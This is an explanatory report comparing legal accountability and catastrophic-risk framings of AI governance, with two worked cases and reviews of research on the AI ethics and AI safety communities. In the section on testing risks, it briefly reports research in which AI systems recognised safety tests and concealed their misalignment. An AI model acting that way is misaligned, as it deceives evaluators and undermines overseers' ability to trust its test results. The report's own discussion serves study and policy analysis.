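# Legal accountability and catastrophic-risk reduction as aims of AI governance

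## Two ways of judging AI governance

AI governance is the collection of laws, standards, agency practices and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about its purpose. Some use an accountability-centred framing and judge a rule by whether an identifiable actor must answer to those affected, under known rules and with a remedy. Others use an outcome-centred framing and judge a rule by how much it lowers total expected harm (each possible harm weighted by its probability), and above all the probability of a catastrophe. Lawyers tend to favour the first framing and AI safety researchers the second, but scholars of law and economics routinely reason about outcomes, and many computer scientists in AI ethics focus on accountability.

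### Two cases

In the benefits case, a public agency uses a scoring system to decide who gets financial support. The system makes an error about one applicant and scores her below the cutoff, so the agency denies her support she was entitled to.

In the release case, a company plans to release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time (the exact threshold varies by law). The release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack causing $1 trillion in losses. The company could pay at most $100 billion. A precaution costing $400 million a year would halve that chance.

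The benefits case resembles real disputes. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm driven Decision making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) draws on American lawsuits by people with disabilities over such decisions, and American state agencies are still testing AI for making them. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one agency claimed its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. The numbers in the release case, however, are hypothetical. Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance of such an attack, which is a large part of the difficulty.

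In the benefits case, someone who cares about accountability will ask whether the agency told the applicant that a machine had scored her and which records it used. They will also ask whether she can see and correct those records, whether an official who had no part in the refusal can reverse it, and who will compensate her for the months without money. These questions apply no matter how many other people the system misjudged. Even if the system is right 99 times in 100, by this standard the agency has failed the hundredth person if that person has no recourse.

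Someone who judges by outcomes starts with how often the system wrongly refuses people and how that compares with the caseworkers it replaced. They also ask how much a wrongful refusal hurts, and whether the money spent on a hearing would prevent more harm if the agency spent it on cleaner data. Appeals still matter on this view, mostly because they reveal errors. A researcher who worries mainly about catastrophe may not spend long on the benefits case, since even a badly broken benefits system does far less harm than the attack in the release case.

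The release case raises obvious questions for a reader who judges governance by outcomes. Is 1 in 1,000 a good estimate? Does the precaution really halve it, and is there a cheaper one? If this company holds back, will a competitor release something similar next month? On the assumed numbers, the precaution is worth paying for from society's point of view but not from the company's, as the sections on catastrophe and liability derive.

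Accountability is harder to assign in this case, but it matters just as much who decided that a 1 in 1,000 chance was acceptable, and on whose behalf. Before an attack there is no plaintiff, and the very large number of people exposed to the risk don't know that they are. After an attack many people could sue, but the attacker was a third party and the company can cover at most a tenth of the losses.

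The two framings can conflict, even if one seems suited to small harms and the other to large ones. Suppose the agency abolishes hearings, puts the savings into better data, and wrongful refusals fall by a third. Anyone counting harm has a reason to welcome this, but the law professor Frank Pasquale would not. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), he argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if some abstract version of utilitarianism projects that they would be "better off". The disagreement is about whether a fair procedure has value apart from the errors it prevents. Someone focused on outcomes could still defend hearings, because an agency without them may stop noticing its mistakes. Part of the measured fall in errors would then not be real. But this is an empirical claim that could be wrong, and Pasquale's argument doesn't depend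 on it.

Suppose instead that a legislature gives every victim of the attack in the release case a clear right to sue the company in a fast, competent court. By the accountability standard, this is an improvement. But the yearly chance of the attack may not change if the company already expected to lose everything if the attack happened and decided to take the risk.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

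People use "accountability" for almost anything good in an institution. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained about this and offered a narrower meaning, which the later sections adopt. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or an ombudsman. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

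Without the obligation, an actor could give whatever account it liked, or none, and without a specific forum it would have nobody in particular to give it to. Scholars disagree most about the consequences, since some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

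Many practices fail this test. Publishing information fails because transparency doesn't by itself involve scrutiny by a particular forum. A company that posts a safety report on its website before releasing a model has been transparent, but it has been accountable only if some body can question the report, judge it, and trigger consequences. Consulting the public beforehand also fails. Bovens counts it as participation, which may be valuable but doesn't involve judgement.

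Even where a forum exists, it may struggle to identify the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people handle a policy that no outsider can tell who contributed what. In the benefits case, they might include the agency's managers, the vendor that sold the system, the programmers who wrote it and the official who clicked "confirm". A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. The last approach is the fairest and the most laborious. Courts often choose the first because it spares them from working out who did what. Bovens was writing about public bodies, mainly those of the European Union. Extending his scheme to private AI developers seems reasonable, but no parliament oversees a private company by default, so someone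 has to create the forum.

Due process is the oldest legal form of this idea in the benefits setting. It guarantees notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, before or after an adverse decision. The classic American statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. New York already offered a full hearing afterwards, with back pay for those who won. The Court held that this came too late, because a person who depends on welfare may lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting. Before ending payments, officials had to give timely notice with reasons and let the recipient confront adverse witnesses and argue in person before an impartial decision-maker. The ruling concerned people already receiving aid, so it applies less directly to a first-time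 applicant like the one in the benefits case.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court made the guarantee conditional. A man whose disability benefits had ended argued that he should have had the same hearing beforehand. The justices weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under existing procedures together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. They ruled against him, although they accepted that the delay between cutoff and final decision exceeded a year. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decisions usually relied on medical reports, which the justices thought fairly reliable. They also reasoned much as an outcome-minded analyst would, saying that the rules of due process are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases", not by rare exceptions.

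Due process also protects people mainly against decisions about them individually, and gives little help against general rules. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) illustrates the difference with two tax disputes. In 1908 the Supreme Court gave a hearing to people facing a special tax based on facts particular to their situations, but in 1915 it refused one to people facing an across-the-board tax, because not everyone can have a direct voice in a rule that applies to all. The people exposed to the attack in the release case are much more like the second group. If a regulator blocked the release, the developer would have the most obvious due process claim.

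Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. It overlaps with due process, but the two differ when a procedure exists on paper and doesn't work. Citron describes how this happens with automated systems. The notice gives too little information for the person to know what to dispute, the system keeps no record of how it applied the rules, and the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) treat contestability as critical to fairness in government decisions, and add that it can be a valuable way to discover systemic errors. The second reason doesn't depend on a theory of rights, so a reader who judges governance by its outcomes can accept it too.

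### Before the harm and after it

Liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm, usually by paying compensation. In Bovens's terms, the court is the forum and damages are the consequence. Liability is the main example of ex post adjudication, in which a court or agency passes judgment after someone alleges harm or breach. Ex ante regulation consists of rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as requirements for licences, tests and audits.

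Pairing accountability with "after" and outcomes with "before" is only partly right. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes accountability as something that "basically takes place ex post". Bovens agrees that it is retrospective by nature, but points out that officials who expect a hostile judgement adjust their policies in advance. Accountability procedures can also come first, as in *Goldberg*, which required the hearing before the payments stopped. And many people who focus on outcomes favour liability because it can change behaviour before harm occurs. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that companies which don't bear the costs of the risks they create feel freer to take them, an argument that hardly depends on compensating victims.

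The choice of instrument has consequences of its own. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, writes that legislators in the United States and the European Union have converged on risk regulation, by which she means mostly ex ante tools such as impact assessments. She objects that this choice carries assumptions. Risk regulation usually takes for granted that people will use the technology and tries to fix it. It copes badly with harms that are hard to quantify, and it typically does nothing to compensate injured people. But she also makes the case for it in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, where she argues that AI harms tend to be systemic and to occur at scale, that litigants struggle to prove what caused them, and that some haven't happened yet. The release case has all of these features, which make it difficult to address through a lawsuit.

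### Where the framings came from

The accountability-centred framing grew out of administrative law, civil rights law and data protection law. Administrative lawyers had spent the twentieth century working out what agencies owe to individuals, but the existing procedures no longer fit once agencies began to automate. Citron's central example is the programmer who changes a benefits rule while translating it into code and so makes new policy that no legislator or court has reviewed. Civil rights lawyers came to the subject through concern about discrimination, which Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that people could build into software without knowing it. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gave individuals rights to information about automated decisions and, for certain decisions, a right to contest them. Some legal scholars have since found the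 focus inherited from these fields too narrow. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Calo and Citron complain that scholars had mostly asked how to make automation honour existing commitments such as due process, and had neglected broader, structural criticism.

The outcome-centred framing in AI safety has a different origin. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in machines and living things, and to a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Later writers developed this worry into research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and research on global catastrophic risk, which studies unlikely but enormous events, up to human extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) treats several texts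 as influential, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 work on advanced systems that acquire resources in pursuit of their own goals and a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that set the field's early technical agenda.

In this literature and the rest of this report, "catastrophic risk" means the risk of harm on a mass scale. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite, include AI-enabled bioterrorism, cyberterrorism and autonomous warfare among these risks. Statutes set their own thresholds for catastrophic harm, in deaths or dollars.

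Because the two approaches have different origins, they can use "safety" to mean different things. Wang compares two American documents that both claim to be about safety. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) calls for independent audits and protection against discrimination. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, addressed models that could cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether explicit deepfakes are not existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them. Wang reads her remark as raising the question "safety for whom?", which is fair to ask anyone who speaks of risk to humanity in general. But nobody can know in advance who the victims of an attack like the one in the release case would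 be, so the question has no specific answer until it is too late to be useful.

The two groups may disagree partly because they were looking at different kinds of AI. The benefits case involves predictive AI, which produces a score about a person, while the release case involves a general-purpose generative model, which produces text or code for whoever asks. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that the training, outputs and supply chains of generative systems depart from the assumptions behind existing rules. A lawyer who learned the subject from benefits systems could find a decision and a person it was about, but there may be neither when a model has just been released.

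These tendencies have enough exceptions to matter. American administrative law developed a heavily quantitative style of risk assessment between the 1960s and the 1980s, long before most AI safety research existed. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, writes about large-scale risks from AI and makes an argument about incentives, that the organisations building these systems are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Computer scientists helped write Landau and colleagues' recommendations on contestability. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to cover bias and privacy as well as catastrophe, with each project judged on its merits. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge automated decisions in addition to system-wide regulation.

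## What legal training and safety research teach people to look for

Lawyers and AI safety researchers probably notice different things about the same system because of their training. Each group learns a routine for breaking down a problem, and the release case shows how the routines differ.

### Working through a legal claim

Suppose the attack has happened and a hospital has lost its patient records. The hospital's lawyer first identifies the parties. The hospital is the claimant and the attacker is the obvious defendant, but he may be unknown or penniless, so she considers the company that released the model. She could sue the company for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She would have to show that the company owed the hospital a duty of care, although the two never dealt with each other, and that it breached this duty, perhaps by refusing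 to pay for the $400 million precaution.

Then she has to prove causation. In most civil cases the claimant must show that their version of events is more likely than not. The precaution would have halved the chance of an attack. If that is the only evidence, the chance that the precaution would have stopped this particular attack is exactly 50%, just short of what the hospital has to show. The hospital needs more specific evidence, such as logs showing that the attacker used a route the precaution would have closed. If the lawyer proves causation, she turns to the remedy, usually enough money to put the hospital where it would have been without the attack.

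In common-law countries such as England and the United States, lawyers argue over each of these steps by pointing to earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, where the cases are only similar. Suppose a court once made a landlord pay after a burglar came through a door whose broken lock the landlord had ignored. The hospital's lawyer will compare the model to that door, while the company's lawyer will compare it to a crowbar and argue that people don't sue the shop that sold the crowbar.

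### What first-year law students learn

Elizabeth Mertz, an anthropologist and law professor, studied how students pick up this way of thinking. Her team taped the entire first semester of Contracts classes at eight American law schools (Mertz, 2000, *Teaching Lawyers the Language of Law*). Observers in the room noted who spoke and whether the professor had called on them, and coders later went through the transcripts turn by turn. Studying only Contracts classes kept the content fairly constant across different kinds of schools. Three were elite, two regional and three local, according to the American Bar Foundation's *The Language of Law School* (2007), a summary of Mertz's later book.

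New law students tended to start with the story. When a professor asked one student for each side's arguments, she began by saying the plaintiff was a young man, and the professor told her to stick to the arguments. In another class, a student asked indignantly whether the rules meant salespeople could lie. The professor answered, "Salespeople can lie; salespeople do lie, constantly". When she protested that this was unfair, the professor refused to accept fairness as a general proposition.

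In the eight classrooms Mertz studied, professors wanted students to look for legal authority, including which court wrote the opinion, how the case got there and which earlier decisions mattered. They also described people by legal category, such as buyer or seller. One case concerned a boxing match between fighters of different races. One professor conceded that racism might have influenced the court, then returned to the question of damages. Another taught the case without mentioning race. Mertz found the same underlying lesson in all eight classrooms, whether the professor lectured or used the Socratic method of questioning students one after another.

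The students in these classes were learning to see an individual as someone who holds a legal position, which complicates the picture of lawyers as people who care about the wronged individual. In the benefits case, they would ask whether the applicant had received proper notice before asking how she would pay her rent. Mertz sees value in this, because abstract categories treat everyone alike and have sometimes helped stigmatised people get a hearing. She also thinks they conceal how far the law reflects existing inequalities.

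The American Bar Foundation summary also reports that, as the semester went on, professors demanded increasing precision about texts and their history but let students speculate about social conditions with little thought for how anyone might check. A safety researcher would probably find this the strangest part of a legal education, since much of her own work begins with how often something happens.

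Mertz describes her project as a set of comparative case studies, which limits what it can show. She recorded what professors rewarded, but did not test how students reasoned before and after, or how they practised law twenty years later. Contracts may also be the wrong subject for anyone interested in due process, since a class on administrative law would presumably have spent more time on fair hearings.

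### Working through a risk

A safety researcher can start on the release case before anything has gone wrong. She begins by listing threat models, or accounts of how harm could occur. Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024), in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, sort the sources of harm into misuse, system failure and misaligned action, where a system acts autonomously in ways its designers did not intend. The attack in the release case is misuse. The researcher would break it into stages: the attacker gets access, gets useful help from the model, finds a vulnerable target and does the damage before anyone stops him.

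She then estimates how likely the whole sequence is and how bad the result would be. On the assumed numbers, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The precaution halves this, so it is worth having because it saves an expected $500 million and costs $400 million. But if tighter checks on who gets access would save $450 million for $50 million, she would start with those and then work out how much the original precaution still adds.

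Her last step is to ask whether the safeguard would hold in the worst case. Suppose it is a filter that detects half of the known ways of getting the model to help with an attack. It might halve the risk from attackers who choose a method at random, but it does very little against an attacker who finds out how it works and uses one of the other methods. Researchers therefore get skilled people to try to break a safeguard, and give more weight to the best attempt than to the typical one.

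The model may also undermine the test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems recognised that someone was testing their safety and at times concealed their misalignment. A reassuring result from such a system is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

The worst-case check can conflict with the earlier steps. An expected loss is an average that weights each possible loss by its likelihood, while requiring a safeguard to hold against the best possible attacker ignores how rare such attackers are. A researcher with a limited budget may have to choose between lowering the average loss and ruling out the worst one.

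### What each method leaves out

The legal method requires a claimant and usually a past event, and the release case has neither before the attack. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to stop before harm occurs, but they generally require the claimant to show that the harm is likely and that she would suffer it. Both are hard to show when the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 and the risk is spread across the whole public.

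A lawyer also starts with the client who brings a case. If the benefits system wrongly refused 10,000 people and only one of them sued, she could win her case without anyone counting the other 9,999.

The safety method has a different gap. The company in the release case might start blocking accounts whose questions look dangerous. This would lower the expected loss, but it would also lock out a vaccine researcher whose questions resemble an attacker's. The safety researcher can count the vaccine researcher's lost work as a small harm, but the calculation doesn't require the company to give her a reason or let her appeal.

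Expected-loss estimates leave out fair distribution for a similar reason. Two releases can have the same expected loss even if one would harm the company's own customers and the other would harm people who have never used its products. An analyst can correct for this by counting some people's losses more heavily, but she has to think of doing it and then defend the weights.

Consent is harder to add because it isn't an amount of harm. Someone who accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk and someone who had the same risk imposed on them face the same expected loss. Arbel and colleagues include individual autonomy among the things that AI safety should protect, so the omission isn't a matter of principle. But counting lost autonomy as one more harm to minimise doesn't give people a say in the decision.

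### Traditions that mix the two

Some lawyers have worked with expected losses for decades. Law and economics, a school of thought that spread through American universities and courts from the 1970s, judges legal rules largely by their effects on incentives and efficiency. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) gives the example of accident law, where the economic definition of reasonable care says a precaution should cost no more than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. The safety researcher made the same calculation, adjusted for a precaution that removes only half of the risk. She used it to decide whether the precaution was worth buying, and a court could use it afterwards to decide whether the company had been careless.

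Ash and his co-authors also studied what happened when practising judges learned to think this way. From 1976 the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran an intensive two-week course, and by 1990 about 40% of the federal judiciary had attended. The researchers compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using other judges to account for trends over time. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences.

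Many AI safety researchers use similar reasoning to argue for more regulation, so an interest in expected outcomes doesn't determine whether someone supports or opposes it. The judges may also have picked up political views from the course. Ash and colleagues report that business and conservative foundations funded it, and quote a regular instructor who thought the liberal economists mostly got harmless topics.

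Environmental and administrative law combine the two approaches in a different way. An American agency that wants to limit a pollutant typically estimates how many illnesses or deaths the limit would prevent and what it would cost. It then publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and gives reasons that it may have to defend in court. The estimate is outcome-centred, while the comments and the court case let people object, though without an individual hearing. Companies with in-house lawyers can take part more easily than most residents can.

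Law and AI safety is a much newer field. In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and eight legal scholars published the resulting research agenda in Lawfare in March 2024. Arbel and colleagues argue that alignment is a version of a problem lawyers know well, in which one person relies on another whose interests may differ, as an employer relies on an employee. They also say that lawyers are trained to design rules for complex systems whose risks are hard to foresee. Mertz's first-year students were mostly learning to argue from existing rules, so if law schools teach students to design them, they presumably do so later.

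The agenda covers most fields of law, but its questions are mostly ones that someone trying to reduce large-scale risk would ask. One is whether AI companies could agree to pause development without breaking antitrust law. Another is whether limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, affects companies' decisions to deploy dangerous systems. One of the nine questions on constitutional and administrative law is whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would count as a "taking", for which the government might owe the model's owner compensation. None of the nine is about notice or a hearing for a person whom an AI system has judged.

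Kolt and colleagues, 17 authors from law, computer science and other fields, propose bringing law into the design of the systems themselves. They call this legal alignment and divide it into three lines of research:

- Developers could train a system to follow the content of the law, whether or not the law formally applies to it. A system that markets a product would then avoid fraud as a human seller must.
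- They could borrow methods of legal interpretation, so that a system handles an ambiguous instruction somewhat as a judge handles an ambiguous statute.
- They could copy legal structures. The law of agency sometimes obliges an agent to go back to the person it acts for and ask what they want, and a developer could build in the same habit.

The main argument for legal alignment is legitimacy. Companies write most of the principles their systems follow, often with little public input, while in a democracy the law ideally comes from institutions that answer to the public. Following the law therefore partly addresses the lack of consent, since people had at least an indirect say in the rules. Hard questions remain, including which country's law a system should follow when its developer, servers and users are in different places.

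Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound that other methods should supplement, and they distinguish it from regulating developers. This distinction matters for accountability because if a system trained to avoid fraud commits it anyway, the victim still has to rely on ordinary law to find a person or company to make a claim against.

### Does training explain the difference?

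Training can change how people reason, sometimes quickly. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found that brief lessons on the law of large numbers (that averages from larger samples are more reliable) led people to reason statistically more often and better. The judges' course suggests that two weeks of training can affect people with long legal careers, although Ash and his co-authors cannot completely rule out that judges chose to attend when their views were already shifting.

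Self-selection makes the effect of training hard to isolate, because people who go to law school may already care about different things from people who go into AI safety. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, got around this problem by studying students at Yale Law School, which assigns first-term students to instructors at random. Some students had learned contracts or torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) from economists, and others from people with a background in the humanities.

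The researchers had 66 of these students make repeated choices about dividing money with an anonymous stranger, and varied how much it cost to give the stranger a dollar. As giving gets more expensive, someone who wants the largest total will spend less on it, while someone who wants equality will spend more so that the stranger doesn't fall too far behind. Students of the economists leaned towards the larger total, and students of the humanists towards equality. The random assignment makes this good evidence that teaching had an effect. But it comes from a small group at one elite school, and dividing a few dollars is very different from deciding how to govern AI.

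Self-selection may matter as well. Fisman and colleagues describe earlier research on economics students as mixed, with one pair of authors concluding that economists are "born, not made". Their paper *The distributional preferences of an elite* reports that Yale law students are less fair-minded and much more focused on efficiency than the average American. This counts against the idea that law attracts people who put fairness first, but a comparison with the general public can't separate what the students were like on arrival from what Yale taught them.

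*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest reason to doubt that training explains everything. The researchers gave 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public statutory interpretation problems designed to provoke political bias. The public divided along cultural lines, but the judges and lawyers did not. The students were only modestly less biased than the public. But when asked about risks such as climate change and legal marijuana, the judges were as culturally divided as one might expect of people without legal training.

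If this carries over to AI, legal training and experience would help explain how a lawyer reads a statute on frontier models, but not whether she thinks a catastrophe is likely. That view may depend more on the outlook she had before law school. The weak result for students also suggests that the classroom teaching Mertz describes only begins the process, unless the people who stay in the profession were different from the start.

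Employers could also produce some of the difference. A lawyer has to defend her client's interests, so she will use the same training to attack or defend a developer's safety record, depending on who hired her. But the Yale students' preferences also showed up in the jobs they chose, so employers may be attracting people with certain views as well as shaping them.

Funders have a more obvious influence because they help decide which ideas are heard. Foundations paid for the judges' course. The Center for AI Safety hosted the workshop behind the Lawfare agenda and expressed interest in giving legal scholars computing power and other technical support. Neither fact shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

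The remaining possible explanation is that the two groups study different systems. The Lawfare agenda covers bioterrorism and cyberattacks even though scholars with legal training wrote it. Paying attention to frontier models may have changed what they looked for, or people who already worried about catastrophe may have been more likely to accept an invitation to the workshop. One test would be to give benefits lawyers the release case and safety researchers the benefits case. If the lawyers started estimating probabilities and the researchers started asking about appeals, training would seem much less important than it does now.

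## What studies of the two communities have found

Most of the evidence about how far the two framings divide people comes from studies of AI ethics and AI safety as research fields. These fields only roughly match the accountability-centred and outcome-centred framings, respectively, because AI ethics also includes a great deal of work on measuring bias, and many of its authors are computer scientists. Two further studies look at lawyers directly.

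### How often the fields address each other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers, 1,775 on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers come from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, and go back to 2018, when both began. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they gathered the safety papers by extending an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

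They then used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. An ethics paper that attacks AI safety throughout would score high on engagement and low on integration. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so each paper falls into one of four types based on whether it is high or low on each measure. The figures leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

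| Type | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores in the first row don't show whether it is deliberate. A paper on how image classifiers cope with noisy data gets the same low scores whether its author refuses to engage with AI ethics or had no reason to mention it. A useful comparison would be the figure for two neighbouring fields that nobody thinks are feuding, such as contract law and tax law, which might not be much lower.

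About a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field at least once, mostly in passing, which is more than a reader would expect from the 95.4% figure.

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had initially classed as something other than disengagement, and 100 chosen at random from those it had classed as disengagement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanations and changed their own scores if they were persuaded. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures partly reflect how persuasive they found the explanations.

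The random sample is also small. A check of 100 papers could easily miss a 1% error rate, and 1% of the disengaged papers is about 34, slightly more than the total number of confrontational papers. The counts for the small categories could therefore be far off, though the overall pattern would hold.

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics. Some argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others argue that talk of future threats hides present harm. Safety papers make up 38 of the 59 that bridge the fields. This doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers are more open-minded, since researchers who think another field rests on a mistake have good reason to say so. The study also probably undercounts bridging papers, because it left out "sociotechnical AI safety", an effort to bring social science into safety research that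 the two authors call a natural candidate for bridging.

### Shared topics with different purposes

The vocabularies of the two fields differ in much the same way as the benefits case and the release case. Concern about a lack of recourse appears almost only in the ethics papers, and words about catastrophe appear almost only in the safety papers.

To find overlap, one of the two authors read titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels from a combined list of risks and remedies. A topic counted as shared when papers from one field received labels written for the other. Transparency and governance both counted as shared, but nobody independent checked the labelling.

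On transparency, ethics researchers study how automated decisions are explained, including cases where no explanation exists or where the affected person can't act on the one given. The applicant in the benefits case needs this work. Safety researchers are more interested in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model so that people can monitor and control it. That would help her very little in an appeal, and a clear explanation of her score would not help anyone find out whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack.

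Researchers in both fields regard weak international coordination as a risk. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics papers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep people accountable, while safety papers treat it more as a way to keep systems robust and reliable. Similarly, ethics papers discuss open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in terms of accountability, while safety papers discuss them in terms of misuse. Even when people from both fields discuss the same measure, such as audits, they may want different things from it.

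For the 163 papers not classed as disengaged, a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded whether each paper endorsed, qualified, contested or merely described particular risks and remedies. Across 1,254 such judgments, papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71%, accepted it with qualifications in 26% and contested it in only 1.4%. Authors who write about the other field seem to reject much less than the public quarrel suggests.

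Public oversight, including independent audits and incident reporting, is also a surprisingly common theme in safety papers that bridge the fields. It appears in 13 of those 38 papers but only 1 of the 21 bridging ethics papers. The numbers are small, and again nobody checked the coding independently. If the pattern is real, some people who started with large-scale risk now want a forum that can question developers, which is close to what Bovens means by accountability.

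The two fields overlap very little in engineering. About 20% of disengaged papers deal with making systems resilient to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers do. The filter in the release case belongs to this kind of research, though whether it also locks out the vaccine researcher is a question for both fields.

### Who writes with whom

Researchers may collaborate even if their papers don't refer to each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied collaboration in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to cut the set to 6,442. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They classified authors by their papers in the same way, and mapped co-authorship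 among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations join two people from the same field. The sizes of the two groups suggest that the figure would be around half if authors chose partners without regard to field, so the preference for partners from the same field is strong.

But the number seems to cover only the specialists. Roytburg and Miller also give separate rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and the three percentages are consistent if the calculation excludes every collaboration with a mixed author. Mixed authors, who have published on both sides, make up 51% of the network, so it is odd to call the network deeply insular.

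They may not have done so, because the keywords are crude. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "interpretability" is on the safety list, so a single paper about explaining a model's output could count as mixed. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords flagged 41% of the papers that didn't belong in safety, and the ethics keywords flagged 56% of those that didn't belong in ethics. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but each paper's field still depended on the keywords.

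Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authorship linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. A few prolific people connect most of this network regardless of field, so the concentration is weak evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

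The gap between the two communities is modest. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But pairs of ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected at that distance, at only 15%.

The paper calls the divide a "schism", which seems too strong for these numbers. It acknowledges that co-authorship misses other kinds of influence. For example, the data would not show that a safety researcher had changed her mind after reading Citron on due process.

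### What researchers accept as evidence

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers for their views, which neither of these studies did. For *Studying People to Study AI*, they surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields and interviewed 17 about human research, meaning work that collects data directly from people through methods such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. They divided the survey respondents into 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance and 10 normative researchers.

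Research on people matters to both framings. In the benefits case, researchers have to ask refused applicants what happened to them, because benchmarks don't record harms such as missed rent payments. In the release case, one way to estimate the danger is an uplift study, a randomised trial of how much AI adds to what people can do.

In the survey, all the groups valued human research more than they practised it. They differed when rating specific methods for four scenarios, including biased decisions and human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives. Among technical researchers the gap was about 0.42 points, and in the statistical model's estimates it nearly disappeared for future risks. This is partly because researchers can't interview the victims of an attack that hasn't happened.

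The technical researchers also collaborated less across disciplines, and some interviewees described a bias against qualitative work. One sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues are obsessed with scale and don't see how much they could learn from ten people. The value of studying so few people would be obvious to a lawyer, since many legal rules began with a single person's complaint.

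Technical and sociotechnical researchers mostly agreed about how severe the scenarios were, though governance researchers thought they were more imminent. If this held generally, the two communities would disagree more about how to study harms than about which ones matter, which would be easier to resolve.

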